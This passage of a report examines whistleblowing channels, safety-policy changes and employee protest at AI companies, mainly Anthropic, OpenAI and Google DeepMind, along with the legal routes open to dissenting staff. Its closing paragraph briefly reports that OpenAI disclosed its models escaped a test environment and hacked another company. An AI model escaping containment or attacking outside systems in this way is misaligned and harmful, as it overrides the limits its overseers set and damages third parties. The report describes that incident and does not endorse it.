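Anthropic published its own, much narrower reporting rules in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), they covered only suspected failures to follow the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic dealt with other misconduct under unpublished policies. Employees, board members and probably some outside research partners could report.

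Anonymous reports went through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting system, to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the RSP. Jared Kaplan held that position at the time, and complaints about his conduct went to Anthropic's president.

AIWI praised Anthropic as the first AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The praise is a bit generous, since SB 53 was about to require large developers to give covered employees an anonymous channel. AIWI also questioned Anthropic's statement that the law protects staff who report RSP breaches internally, and could not tell which law Anthropic meant. This matters to anyone relying on the statement, because the RSP is voluntary and breaching it isn't necessarily illegal.

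In February 2026 Anthropic improved the channel when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as version 3.0. People making a report can now choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. A complaint about the officer must reach at least one member of the board. Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, record its findings and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not Anthropic found them justified, and immediate notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. OpenAI makes no similar promise about reporting to its board.

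In the same version, Anthropic says it will not use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns or revealing that such a clause exists. This adds to the RSP much of what Sam McCandlish had promised in 2024. In a March 2026 entry in its log of RSP changes, Anthropic wrote that it had also given employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. That could help a researcher who is unsure what the policy requires and doesn't want to accuse a colleague.

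### The publication campaign and the quality scores

AIWI had been pressing companies since July 2025 to publish the rules for their reporting channels. More than 30 organisations and experts supported the campaign, including Transparency International, the Government Accountability Project and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In its open call, *AI Companies*, AIWI argued that outsiders cannot judge a channel whose rules are secret, and that many people inside the companies do not know or trust their own channels. It said publication would do companies little harm because a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets.

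The campaign asks companies to publish their policies first and then their results, such as the number of reports, what came of them and how many of the people who made them later left the company. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that one company had responded with a cease-and-desist letter, but he declined to name it because he was still trying to work with it.

The Future of Life Institute assessed the policies themselves. In November 2025 the institute gave eight companies marks from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, which it grouped under five headings. The results for the five American companies were:

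| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation process | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Oversight of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The criteria for reporting channels included anonymous two-way messaging and a separate route for complaints about senior executives. The AI safety criteria included whether a company protected people who reported breaches of its safety framework or the deception of outside evaluators. The top three companies did well on both sets of criteria but badly on how they handled reports once made. None of the eight companies got any points for acknowledging reports within seven days, allowing an appeal, or watching for retaliation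 for a year afterwards.

Some of the high marks are doubtful. Anthropic had not yet published its policy, and Google had published only a general code of conduct, so their marks must depend heavily on what they told the institute in a survey. In its survey answers, OpenAI said it fully protected disclosures to outside parties, which the question defined to include journalists (Future of Life Institute, 2025). But its accompanying note mentioned only government agencies, and its published policy listed leaks among the security problems that staff should report. OpenAI still scored 10 out of 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media.

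The survey is more useful for comparing what the companies promised. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they protected former employees from retaliation, while OpenAI listed only current employees and contractors. xAI said its policy covered violations of law but none of the other safety concerns listed. OpenAI also said it now used non-disparagement clauses only in mutual agreements, which matches its 2024 promise.

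The scores are now out of date for OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic got its zero for making its policy accessible a month before it published the RSP part. OpenAI would presumably gain marks for acknowledging misconduct reports within two business days. It now also says it may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after some investigations close, which is much less than a year of monitoring.

Google's position is less clear. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that Google's openness about its whistleblower policy was one of the improvements companies had made. But the institute had given Google only 2 out of 10 for accessibility, and in January 2026 AIWI still counted Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not published their policies.

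The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The grades also cover company structure, so they do not measure whistleblowing alone. Even a well-rated policy is weak evidence of how a company will treat someone who embarrasses it. The institute thought Meta's written policy reasonable, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Transformer reported that Meta had used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical book about the company.

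### What Anthropic changed in its safety policy

Anthropic's rewrite of the RSP on 24 February 2026 is a good test of these channels because the company made a large change of course openly and through its own procedures.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, required the company to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that perhaps the most notable part was its commitment to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original commitment in the same way.

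Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still contained the commitment. Anthropic summarized the policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But under a footnote, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic had also left the higher safety levels largely undefined, so staff who joined because of the policy were relying partly on standards that nobody had written yet.

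Anthropic had also loosened the policy before. In version 2.2, the security standard for the third safety level, ASL-3, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor and argued that few employees could steal a model anyway. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month.

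Version 3.0 went much further and dropped the general promise to pause. It separated the safety measures Anthropic would take whatever other companies did from those it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It now commits to delay development in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that could roughly double the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress.

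In one of them, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the duty ends if it loses its lead. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

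Suppose instead that Anthropic and a less careful rival are both a few months from a highly capable model. Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its rival is not safe, so neither commitment applies. Anthropic may continue even if it cannot show that its own model is safe. Under the old policy, it would have had to stop unless it used the footnote to lower its required safeguards. This scenario is hardly unusual, and a promise to stop would matter a great deal in it.

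Anthropic also took on new duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and disclose when a model poses a significant risk, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the existing risk, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside experts must review any significantly redacted report on a highly capable model. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

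The most useful addition for researchers may be that staff with regular clearance can read the full Risk Reports, so more people will know enough to notice if the public version is misleading. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised more about what it would do, but an employee can more easily prove that an account of the risks is misleading than that a release was premature.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

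Anthropic (2026) explained that its original theory had only partly worked. The RSP had pushed the company to build better safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had found it hard to tell when a model crossed a danger threshold. By 2026, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

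Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results made that difficult. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for later models might also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, that called the highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible". The company said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

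Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, and someone who joined Anthropic to reduce the danger from AI could well agree with it. But it could also have been made in 2023, when Anthropic had competitors and still chose to adopt the RSP unilaterally. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it gave up the promise before it was forced to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

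Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index called such changes a "moving goalpost", and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its retreat on pausing. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and that some of the four now made stopping conditional on what their competitors did. If several companies adopt such conditions, each can wait for the others to stop first. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the report suggested that the industry's voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. Anthropic still ranked first in the index, with a C+.

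### Why the channel could not help objectors

A researcher who discovered on 23 February 2026 that Anthropic planned to train a model without the safeguards the RSP required could have reported a breach anonymously, and Anthropic's rules would have applied to the complaint. (There is no evidence of any such plan.) Two days later, under the new version of the RSP, the same plan might have broken no commitment if a less careful competitor was close behind. The researcher would have needed to find a breach of the new version, such as a misleading Risk Report or a missing board approval.

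The breaches that employees can report are often smaller. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. An employee could properly have reported either lapse as non-compliance. When the company removed the policy's central promise sixteen months later, employees had no non-compliance to report.

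Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no right to veto them. Anthropic describes its governance rules as similar to those in the previous version. Employees have no formal role. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so staff outside the discussions may get no advance notice. The company may well have asked many employees for their views informally, but it did not have to, and little of what they thought has become public.

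The Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports of non-compliance, interprets the policy and proposes amendments to it. These jobs combine awkwardly because, when a researcher reports a practice that conflicts with the RSP, the officer could either correct the practice or propose changing the rule. Sending the report to another executive bypasses the officer at first, but the officer can still propose an amendment.

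A broader channel would at least let the researcher be heard. Under OpenAI's 2026 policy, a researcher could object to a weakened safety policy, because a safety concern need not involve a violation. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its unpublished whistleblowing policy also covered credible safety concerns when no specific rule had been broken. But OpenAI's Compliance team would ask whether the right people had made the decision with enough information, and a rewrite that the board had considered and approved would easily meet that test.

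A researcher could also criticise version 3.0 in public without revealing secrets, since Anthropic had published the text and its reasons. Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement clauses means her contract should not stop her. However, that promise limits what Anthropic can put in an agreement and does not guarantee that she would keep her job. The RSP's protection from retaliation appears in the rules on reporting non-compliance, and an essay arguing that the new policy is a mistake is not a report of non-compliance.

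In April 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.1 after outside readers pointed out unclear passages. The new version tightened the definition of the threshold for automated AI research and stated that the company remained free to pause development whenever it thought appropriate, but an employee still could not report the company for choosing not to pause. Anthropic said neither edit significantly changed the policy.

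Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power. The trustees can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief them regularly. None of the changes Anthropic logged up to May restored the old commitment to pause. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

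## Former employees and OpenAI's restructuring

Former employees had stronger grounds to object to OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business than employees have when a company rewrites its safety policy. The mission was in the nonprofit's founding documents, and the law limits how far a charity's directors can depart from its purpose. OpenAI had also spent years telling recruits that nonprofit control made it different from its rivals. Some of those recruits took their objections to a federal court and two state attorneys general.

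### The plan and the terms

From 2019 the nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary whose investors and employees could earn only capped profits. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation and run the business itself, while the nonprofit would keep shares and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Critics objected that control of a leading AI developer would serve the nonprofit's purpose better than any amount of money. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had been reviewing the plan since October 2024 in coordination with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, after prompting by both offices, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October the two attorneys general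 agreed not to object, on the conditions described earlier, which left the OpenAI Foundation in control of OpenAI Group.

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation keeps control only as long as it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. Experts and advocates quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* called the control nominal and saw many ways the company could end up in charge.

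### The brief in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose. On 11 April 2025, while the original plan still stood, twelve former employees asked the court to accept a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Musk. Such a brief lets people who are not parties to a case offer the judge information or arguments, but it does not give them a claim of their own.

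The signers had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, mostly on safety and policy. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, names them as Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the brief for them.

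The former employees said OpenAI had used its nonprofit control to hire and keep them. Executives had repeatedly stressed how much the structure mattered to the mission, including at an all-staff meeting in late 2020, according to The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) also reported the meeting. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* recounts that some recruits had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they trusted the nonprofit's oversight. The former employees also thought the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful project close to AGI would lose its credibility if shareholders controlled the company, because shareholders would want it to race ahead.

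OpenAI had told the same court nearly the opposite, that its structure made it harder to attract and keep skilled people because competitors could offer conventional equity. Both accounts may be true, since a safety researcher choosing an employer in 2019 could easily want different things from an engineer comparing pay packages in 2025.

Markov, a researcher who had since moved to Anthropic, went further in a three-page declaration filed with the brief. He had concluded that the Charter was a "smoke screen", used "to attract and retain idealistic talent" without restraining the company. He based this mainly on his belief that Altman had lied to staff about the exit agreements and on the restructuring plan, which he thought contradicted the Charter. These are reasons to distrust Altman, but they are indirect evidence of what OpenAI intended when it wrote the Charter in 2018. OpenAI pointed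 out in its response that some of the group worked for a competitor, as Markov did. But he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won.

According to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025), the former employees asked the judge not to dismiss Musk's case. They also wanted the nonprofit to keep its controlling role. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) quotes them as writing that giving up that role "would fundamentally violate its mission".

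Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the former employees' brief, explaining in a footnote that it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage. This was an ordinary ruling, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case asks whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would amount to a legal claim. The parties present evidence later, through witnesses whom the other side can cross-examine. What OpenAI had told its recruits was the subject the former employees knew best, but they had no right to present it unless one of the parties called them.

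### The letter to the attorneys general

Later in April, ten former employees signed a letter to Bonta and Jennings with law professors, nonprofit groups and three Nobel laureates. Five of the ten had also signed the brief, so seventeen former employees signed at least one of the two. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that he was worried about who would own and control the technology once it existed.

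The letter, *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), was better aimed than the brief because its recipients could block the plan. The signers listed questions for the attorneys general to put to OpenAI, such as whether investors had made their money conditional on the restructuring and who could act if the new company harmed humanity. They also asked for specific safeguards, several of which the October terms left out:

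| What the signers asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| A legal duty on OpenAI's leaders to put the mission above profit and winning the race to AGI | The nonprofit's directors have that duty. The company's directors have it only for safety and security questions |
| Enforcement by attorneys general, directors and people with a special interest | The attorneys general kept their powers. Staff gained none |
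| Capped profits for investors, with the rest going to the public | OpenAI dropped the caps. The Foundation owns a share of the company instead |
| The promise to stop competing with a careful project close to AGI | The company must publish the Charter, which still contains it |
| Nonprofit ownership of any AGI that OpenAI builds | No such term. The nonprofit gets access to the company's research and models |

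OpenAI gave up its plan to remove nonprofit control less than two weeks after the letter. The timing suggests the letter may have had some influence, but both attorneys general were already involved, and other groups were also pressing them. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta on 9 April. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent after the change of plan, accused that coalition of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. The former employees probably strengthened the attorneys general's position, though there is no good way to tell by how much.

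### The 2026 trial

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he wanted $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reported that he claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, based on about $38 million he had donated to OpenAI.

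On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their unanimous verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day, saying that substantial evidence supported it (Michigan Public, 2026). She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust.

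No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, and what the company told recruits did not affect the result. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). No decision on an appeal is publicly known.

### Suing over a recruiting promise

Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024, wrote that the original restructuring plan was "Not what I signed up for". California law offers several grounds for suing over such a complaint, but a mission statement is a weak basis for any of them.

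**Promissory fraud** means making a promise with no intention of keeping it. The employee must show that the company made such a promise to get her to rely on it, and that she reasonably did so and lost something as a result. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), California's Supreme Court allowed such a claim from Andrew Lazar. A company had recruited him from New York to Los Angeles with assurances about job security and its finances, which he said it knew were false. The court let him seek what he had lost by giving up his old job, even if his new one was at will.

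The promises made to Lazar concerned his own job and pay. OpenAI's mission is too vague to enforce in the same way, but the company also made more specific statements. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the nonprofit fully controlled the business and that binding commitments capped profits for investors and employees. If a recruiter had repeated those statements, a court could have checked whether they were true.

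Intent is a bigger obstacle. Breaking a promise does not prove that the company never meant to keep it. OpenAI may have sincerely wanted nonprofit control in 2019 and changed its mind when it needed more capital. An employee would need evidence such as an internal message, written while OpenAI was recruiting her, that showed executives already planning to abandon the structure. Private records sometimes come out in litigation, as when jurors in Musk's trial heard about Brockman's personal journal. But before she gets access to the company's files, the employee has to describe the fraud in some detail, including who made the promise, when, and in what words.

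The researcher must then show a loss. Suppose she turned down $600,000 a year from a rival in 2021, took $450,000 at OpenAI and stayed four years, giving up $600,000 in pay over that time. If her OpenAI equity is now worth $3 million, the company will answer that joining left her $2.4 million better off. The cap on profits is the easiest broken promise to prove, but it is also the hardest to show a loss from, because removing a cap can only make an employee's equity more valuable. She might also struggle to show that OpenAI broke its promise about control, because the nonprofit kept formal control in the end.

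She also has to sue in time. Fraud claims in California expire three years after the plaintiff discovers the facts, or should have. When a company drifts from its mission over several years, a plaintiff who sues early has little harm to show, and one who sues late risks facing the defence that defeated Musk.

**Section 970 of California's Labor Code** forbids employers from using statements they know are false to persuade people to move for work. It was meant to protect migrant workers, but it applies to professionals too. The statement must be about one of a few subjects, such as the kind or character of the work, how long it will last or what it pays. Under section 972, an employee who wins can recover double her losses.

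A claim about who controls the company may not count as a claim about the character of the work, but a promise about a team's resources comes closer. Hedley and colleagues accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to give 20% of its computing power to the team responsible for making AGI safe. If a recruiter had used that promise to persuade a researcher to move from London to San Francisco after OpenAI had already decided not to keep it, the researcher would have a reasonable case under section 970. She would not have one if OpenAI made that decision a year after she arrived, because the recruiter's statement was true when he or she made it. A colleague who took the same job without moving could not use the section.

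**Promissory estoppel** lets a court enforce a promise that never became a contract. The employee must show a clear and unambiguous promise, reasonable and foreseeable reliance on it, and a resulting loss, but does not have to prove dishonesty. In *Toscano v. Greene Music* (2004), a man resigned from his job because he had been offered a particular job elsewhere, and the new employer then withdrew the offer. A California appeals court held that he could seek the wages he would have earned by staying in his old job.

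"The nonprofit controls the company" is a statement about the present. To win, a researcher would have to persuade a court that it was also a promise never to change the arrangement, made to an employee whom the company could dismiss at any time. If her offer letter included a clause making it the whole agreement, her reliance on the statement would look less reasonable. The clause would be a weaker defence against a fraud claim, because since 2013 California has allowed evidence that someone obtained a written contract by deceit. Even if she won, the likely remedy would be money for her own loss, and OpenAI could continue restructuring.

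When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it said that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the company's obligation to the Charter first, even if this cost them their financial stake. An employee could argue that this made the Charter's priority a term of her contract and not just recruiting talk. But as OpenAI described them, the agreements protected the company from complaints by investors and staff who lost money because of the mission. They did not clearly give employees the right to complain if the company put profit ahead of the mission.

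### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

**Breach of charitable trust** avoids most of these difficulties. The plaintiff must show that someone holds assets for a charitable purpose and has used them for something else. Charity law tolerates broad purposes, so "benefits all of humanity" is much less of a problem. The plaintiff also doesn't have to prove a personal loss. The court can stop a transaction or order the return of assets, which is what people who care about the mission want.

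An employee who sues usually lacks standing, the right to bring the case. California's nonprofit law lets the attorney general sue, along with the charity itself, its directors and officers, and people with a contractual or property interest in the assets. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, which makes it less clear which state's rules apply, but Delaware also relies mainly on its attorney general to bring these cases. Musk could at least point to money he had given, whereas a researcher was paid for her years of work, normally by the business rather than the nonprofit. Being an executive of OpenAI Group does not by itself make someone an officer of the nonprofit.

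There are sensible reasons for limiting who can sue. A charity's beneficiaries are the public, or in OpenAI's case everyone alive, and they disagree. If any of them could sue, one researcher might demand that OpenAI delay a model while another demanded its release, and the charity would have to pay lawyers to fight both. The attorney general represents all the beneficiaries at once. Directors can sue because they are responsible for the charity and can see its records. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), California's Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees sue, without needing anyone's permission, to stop the majority from changing the college's mission by turning it into a conventional medical school.

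Directors can also act without a lawsuit. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

This system is weak because the people with authority may lack information or the will to act. An attorney general can decline to investigate, or accept a compromise that critics think is too soft. Partly for this reason, Hedley and colleagues wanted people with a special interest to have enforcement rights. California allows a private person to ask the attorney general for permission to sue on the public's behalf, which is called relator status. The attorney general can refuse, and keeps control of the case even after granting permission.

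Filing deadlines are less of a problem for the state than they were for Musk. California's attorney general generally has ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, so a researcher's evidence may be useful long after her own claims have expired.

The October 2025 memorandum also gives the attorney general's office ways to use that evidence. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. If a researcher wrote to the office about a neglected safety commitment, the office could ask about it at the next meeting. More important, Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out no material facts. Someone who could show that OpenAI misled his office during the review would give the state a reason to reopen the settlement.

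## Public letters by employees

Employees who have no right to sue over a company's mission can still refuse as a group to go along with a change of course. Staff at Google and OpenAI have tried this several times since 2018. OpenAI's board gave way within days in 2023, while Google has gone ahead with military contracts that hundreds of its employees opposed.

### The Project Maven letter

In 2017 Google took on work for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees sent Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, a letter that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the project, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 4,000 employees eventually signed, just under 5% of the roughly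 85,000 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet. About a dozen employees resigned.

Google replied that the work was not for offensive use and that its software only flagged images for people to review. But on 1 June the head of its cloud business told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later the company published its AI Principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* links both decisions to the protests inside the company.

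The signers did not get everything they asked for. Google let the contract continue until it expired, and the principles still allowed other work for armed forces. But in October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles.

### OpenAI's staff against the board

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later most of the staff signed a letter telling the directors to resign and to reinstate Altman and Greg Brockman, who had quit in protest. They warned that they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire both men to run a new AI unit. According to Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, about 95% of employees signed, or some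 730 of about 770. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who had voted to remove Altman.

Altman was back by 22 November with a mostly new board. Fortune (2023) credited the threat of a mass departure, along with Microsoft's promise to hire anyone who wanted to leave. That promise made the threat believable, because nobody had to look for work alone and Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Some employees later told reporters that they had felt pressure to sign and had little wish to work for Microsoft, but the directors could not know how many would have stayed.

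The staff also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. An employee with a million dollars of vested shares therefore had a strong reason to sign the letter, whatever she thought of Altman.

The letter is an awkward precedent for people who want to hold a company to its mission, because it opposed the board, which was legally responsible for that mission. The signers complained that directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could in principle be true under a Charter that puts humanity ahead of the company. Many signers may sincerely have thought that the board was itself damaging the mission. Either way, the nonprofit had full legal control of OpenAI but could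 not use that control against nearly all of the staff.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and for autonomous killing without human oversight. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI over classified work. Employees of both companies responded with a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to stand together and keep refusing the same demands.

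The letter was partly an attempt to share information. The signers argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the organisers had no ties to any AI company and had verified that every signer was a current employee, and that about half the signers stayed anonymous.

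The number of signers rose quickly. Lee (2026) counted 176 from Google and 47 from OpenAI on Friday 27 February. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* gave 573 and 93 for the following day. TechRadar put the total at nearly 1,000 after the Pentagon had carried out its threat against Anthropic. The 573 signers from Google were about 0.3% of its 187,000 employees, most of whom do not work on AI. The 93 from OpenAI were probably 1% or 2% of its several thousand staff.

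Neither OpenAI nor Google rejected the letter's principles. Altman told his staff on 27 February that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. According to The Decoder, more than 100 Google AI employees had separately written to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. But OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, and Google reached one in April. Two OpenAI researchers publicly criticised their company's agreement.

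A Google spokeswoman said in April that the company still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". This stated position may match much of what the signers wanted. They cannot easily check whether it is followed, because outsiders and most employees cannot see how the military uses a model on a classified network, and "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways.

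### Google's weapons pledge and the DeepMind union

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles the pledge about weapons and surveillance that the Maven signers had won six years and eight months earlier. Its executives argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

The change mattered particularly at Google DeepMind. When Google bought the London lab in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly secured a promise that nobody would use the lab's technology for military purposes. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes one employee who told WIRED that DeepMind used to make "a big deal about the principles, the red lines".

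In April 2026 more than 560 Google employees, again about 0.3% of the workforce, wrote to Pichai asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that harmful uses could happen on a classified contract without employees knowing. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported that more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers had signed. Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon the same month.

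Some of DeepMind's London staff began organising a union after the 2025 change. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google to recognise them. According to JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize*, the unions' supporters gave the company ten working days to respond and discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as the Gemini assistant. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google declined to recognise the unions but agreed to talks through a public mediation body.

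A union official complained that management had handed the talks to human resources as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. On 12 November the unions applied for a ballot of staff to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles disputes over recognition. The union would represent between 1,000 and 1,200 people. Its supporters intend to demand that Google drop its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, including Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud and AI services to Israel.

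Winning the ballot would not by itself require Google to bargain over those contracts. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google maintains a union could bargain only over holiday pay and hours, not over which projects staff work on. Google is mostly right about what the law can force it to discuss, because compulsory recognition in Britain covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to bargain over other subjects. The organisers also want individuals to have the right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, which is a more promising demand because it concerns the employee's own duties. British law protects strikes only when they are about matters such as workers' terms and duties, so a strike for this right would probably have a stronger claim to protection than one against the Pentagon contract itself.

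The campaign may already have prompted DeepMind to consider a smaller change, to its employment agreement. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had supported the union, resigned in October over the military contracts and published the agreement, which included a lifelong ban on sharing negative opinions about the company. A researcher who signed a critical public letter might therefore have been breaking her contract. Steinhorn, whose account relies on Liguori and pro-union employees, reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend the clause for existing staff.

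### "Pacing the Frontier"

A much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Employees of several AI companies warned in the letter that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research, but did not ask any company to slow down now.

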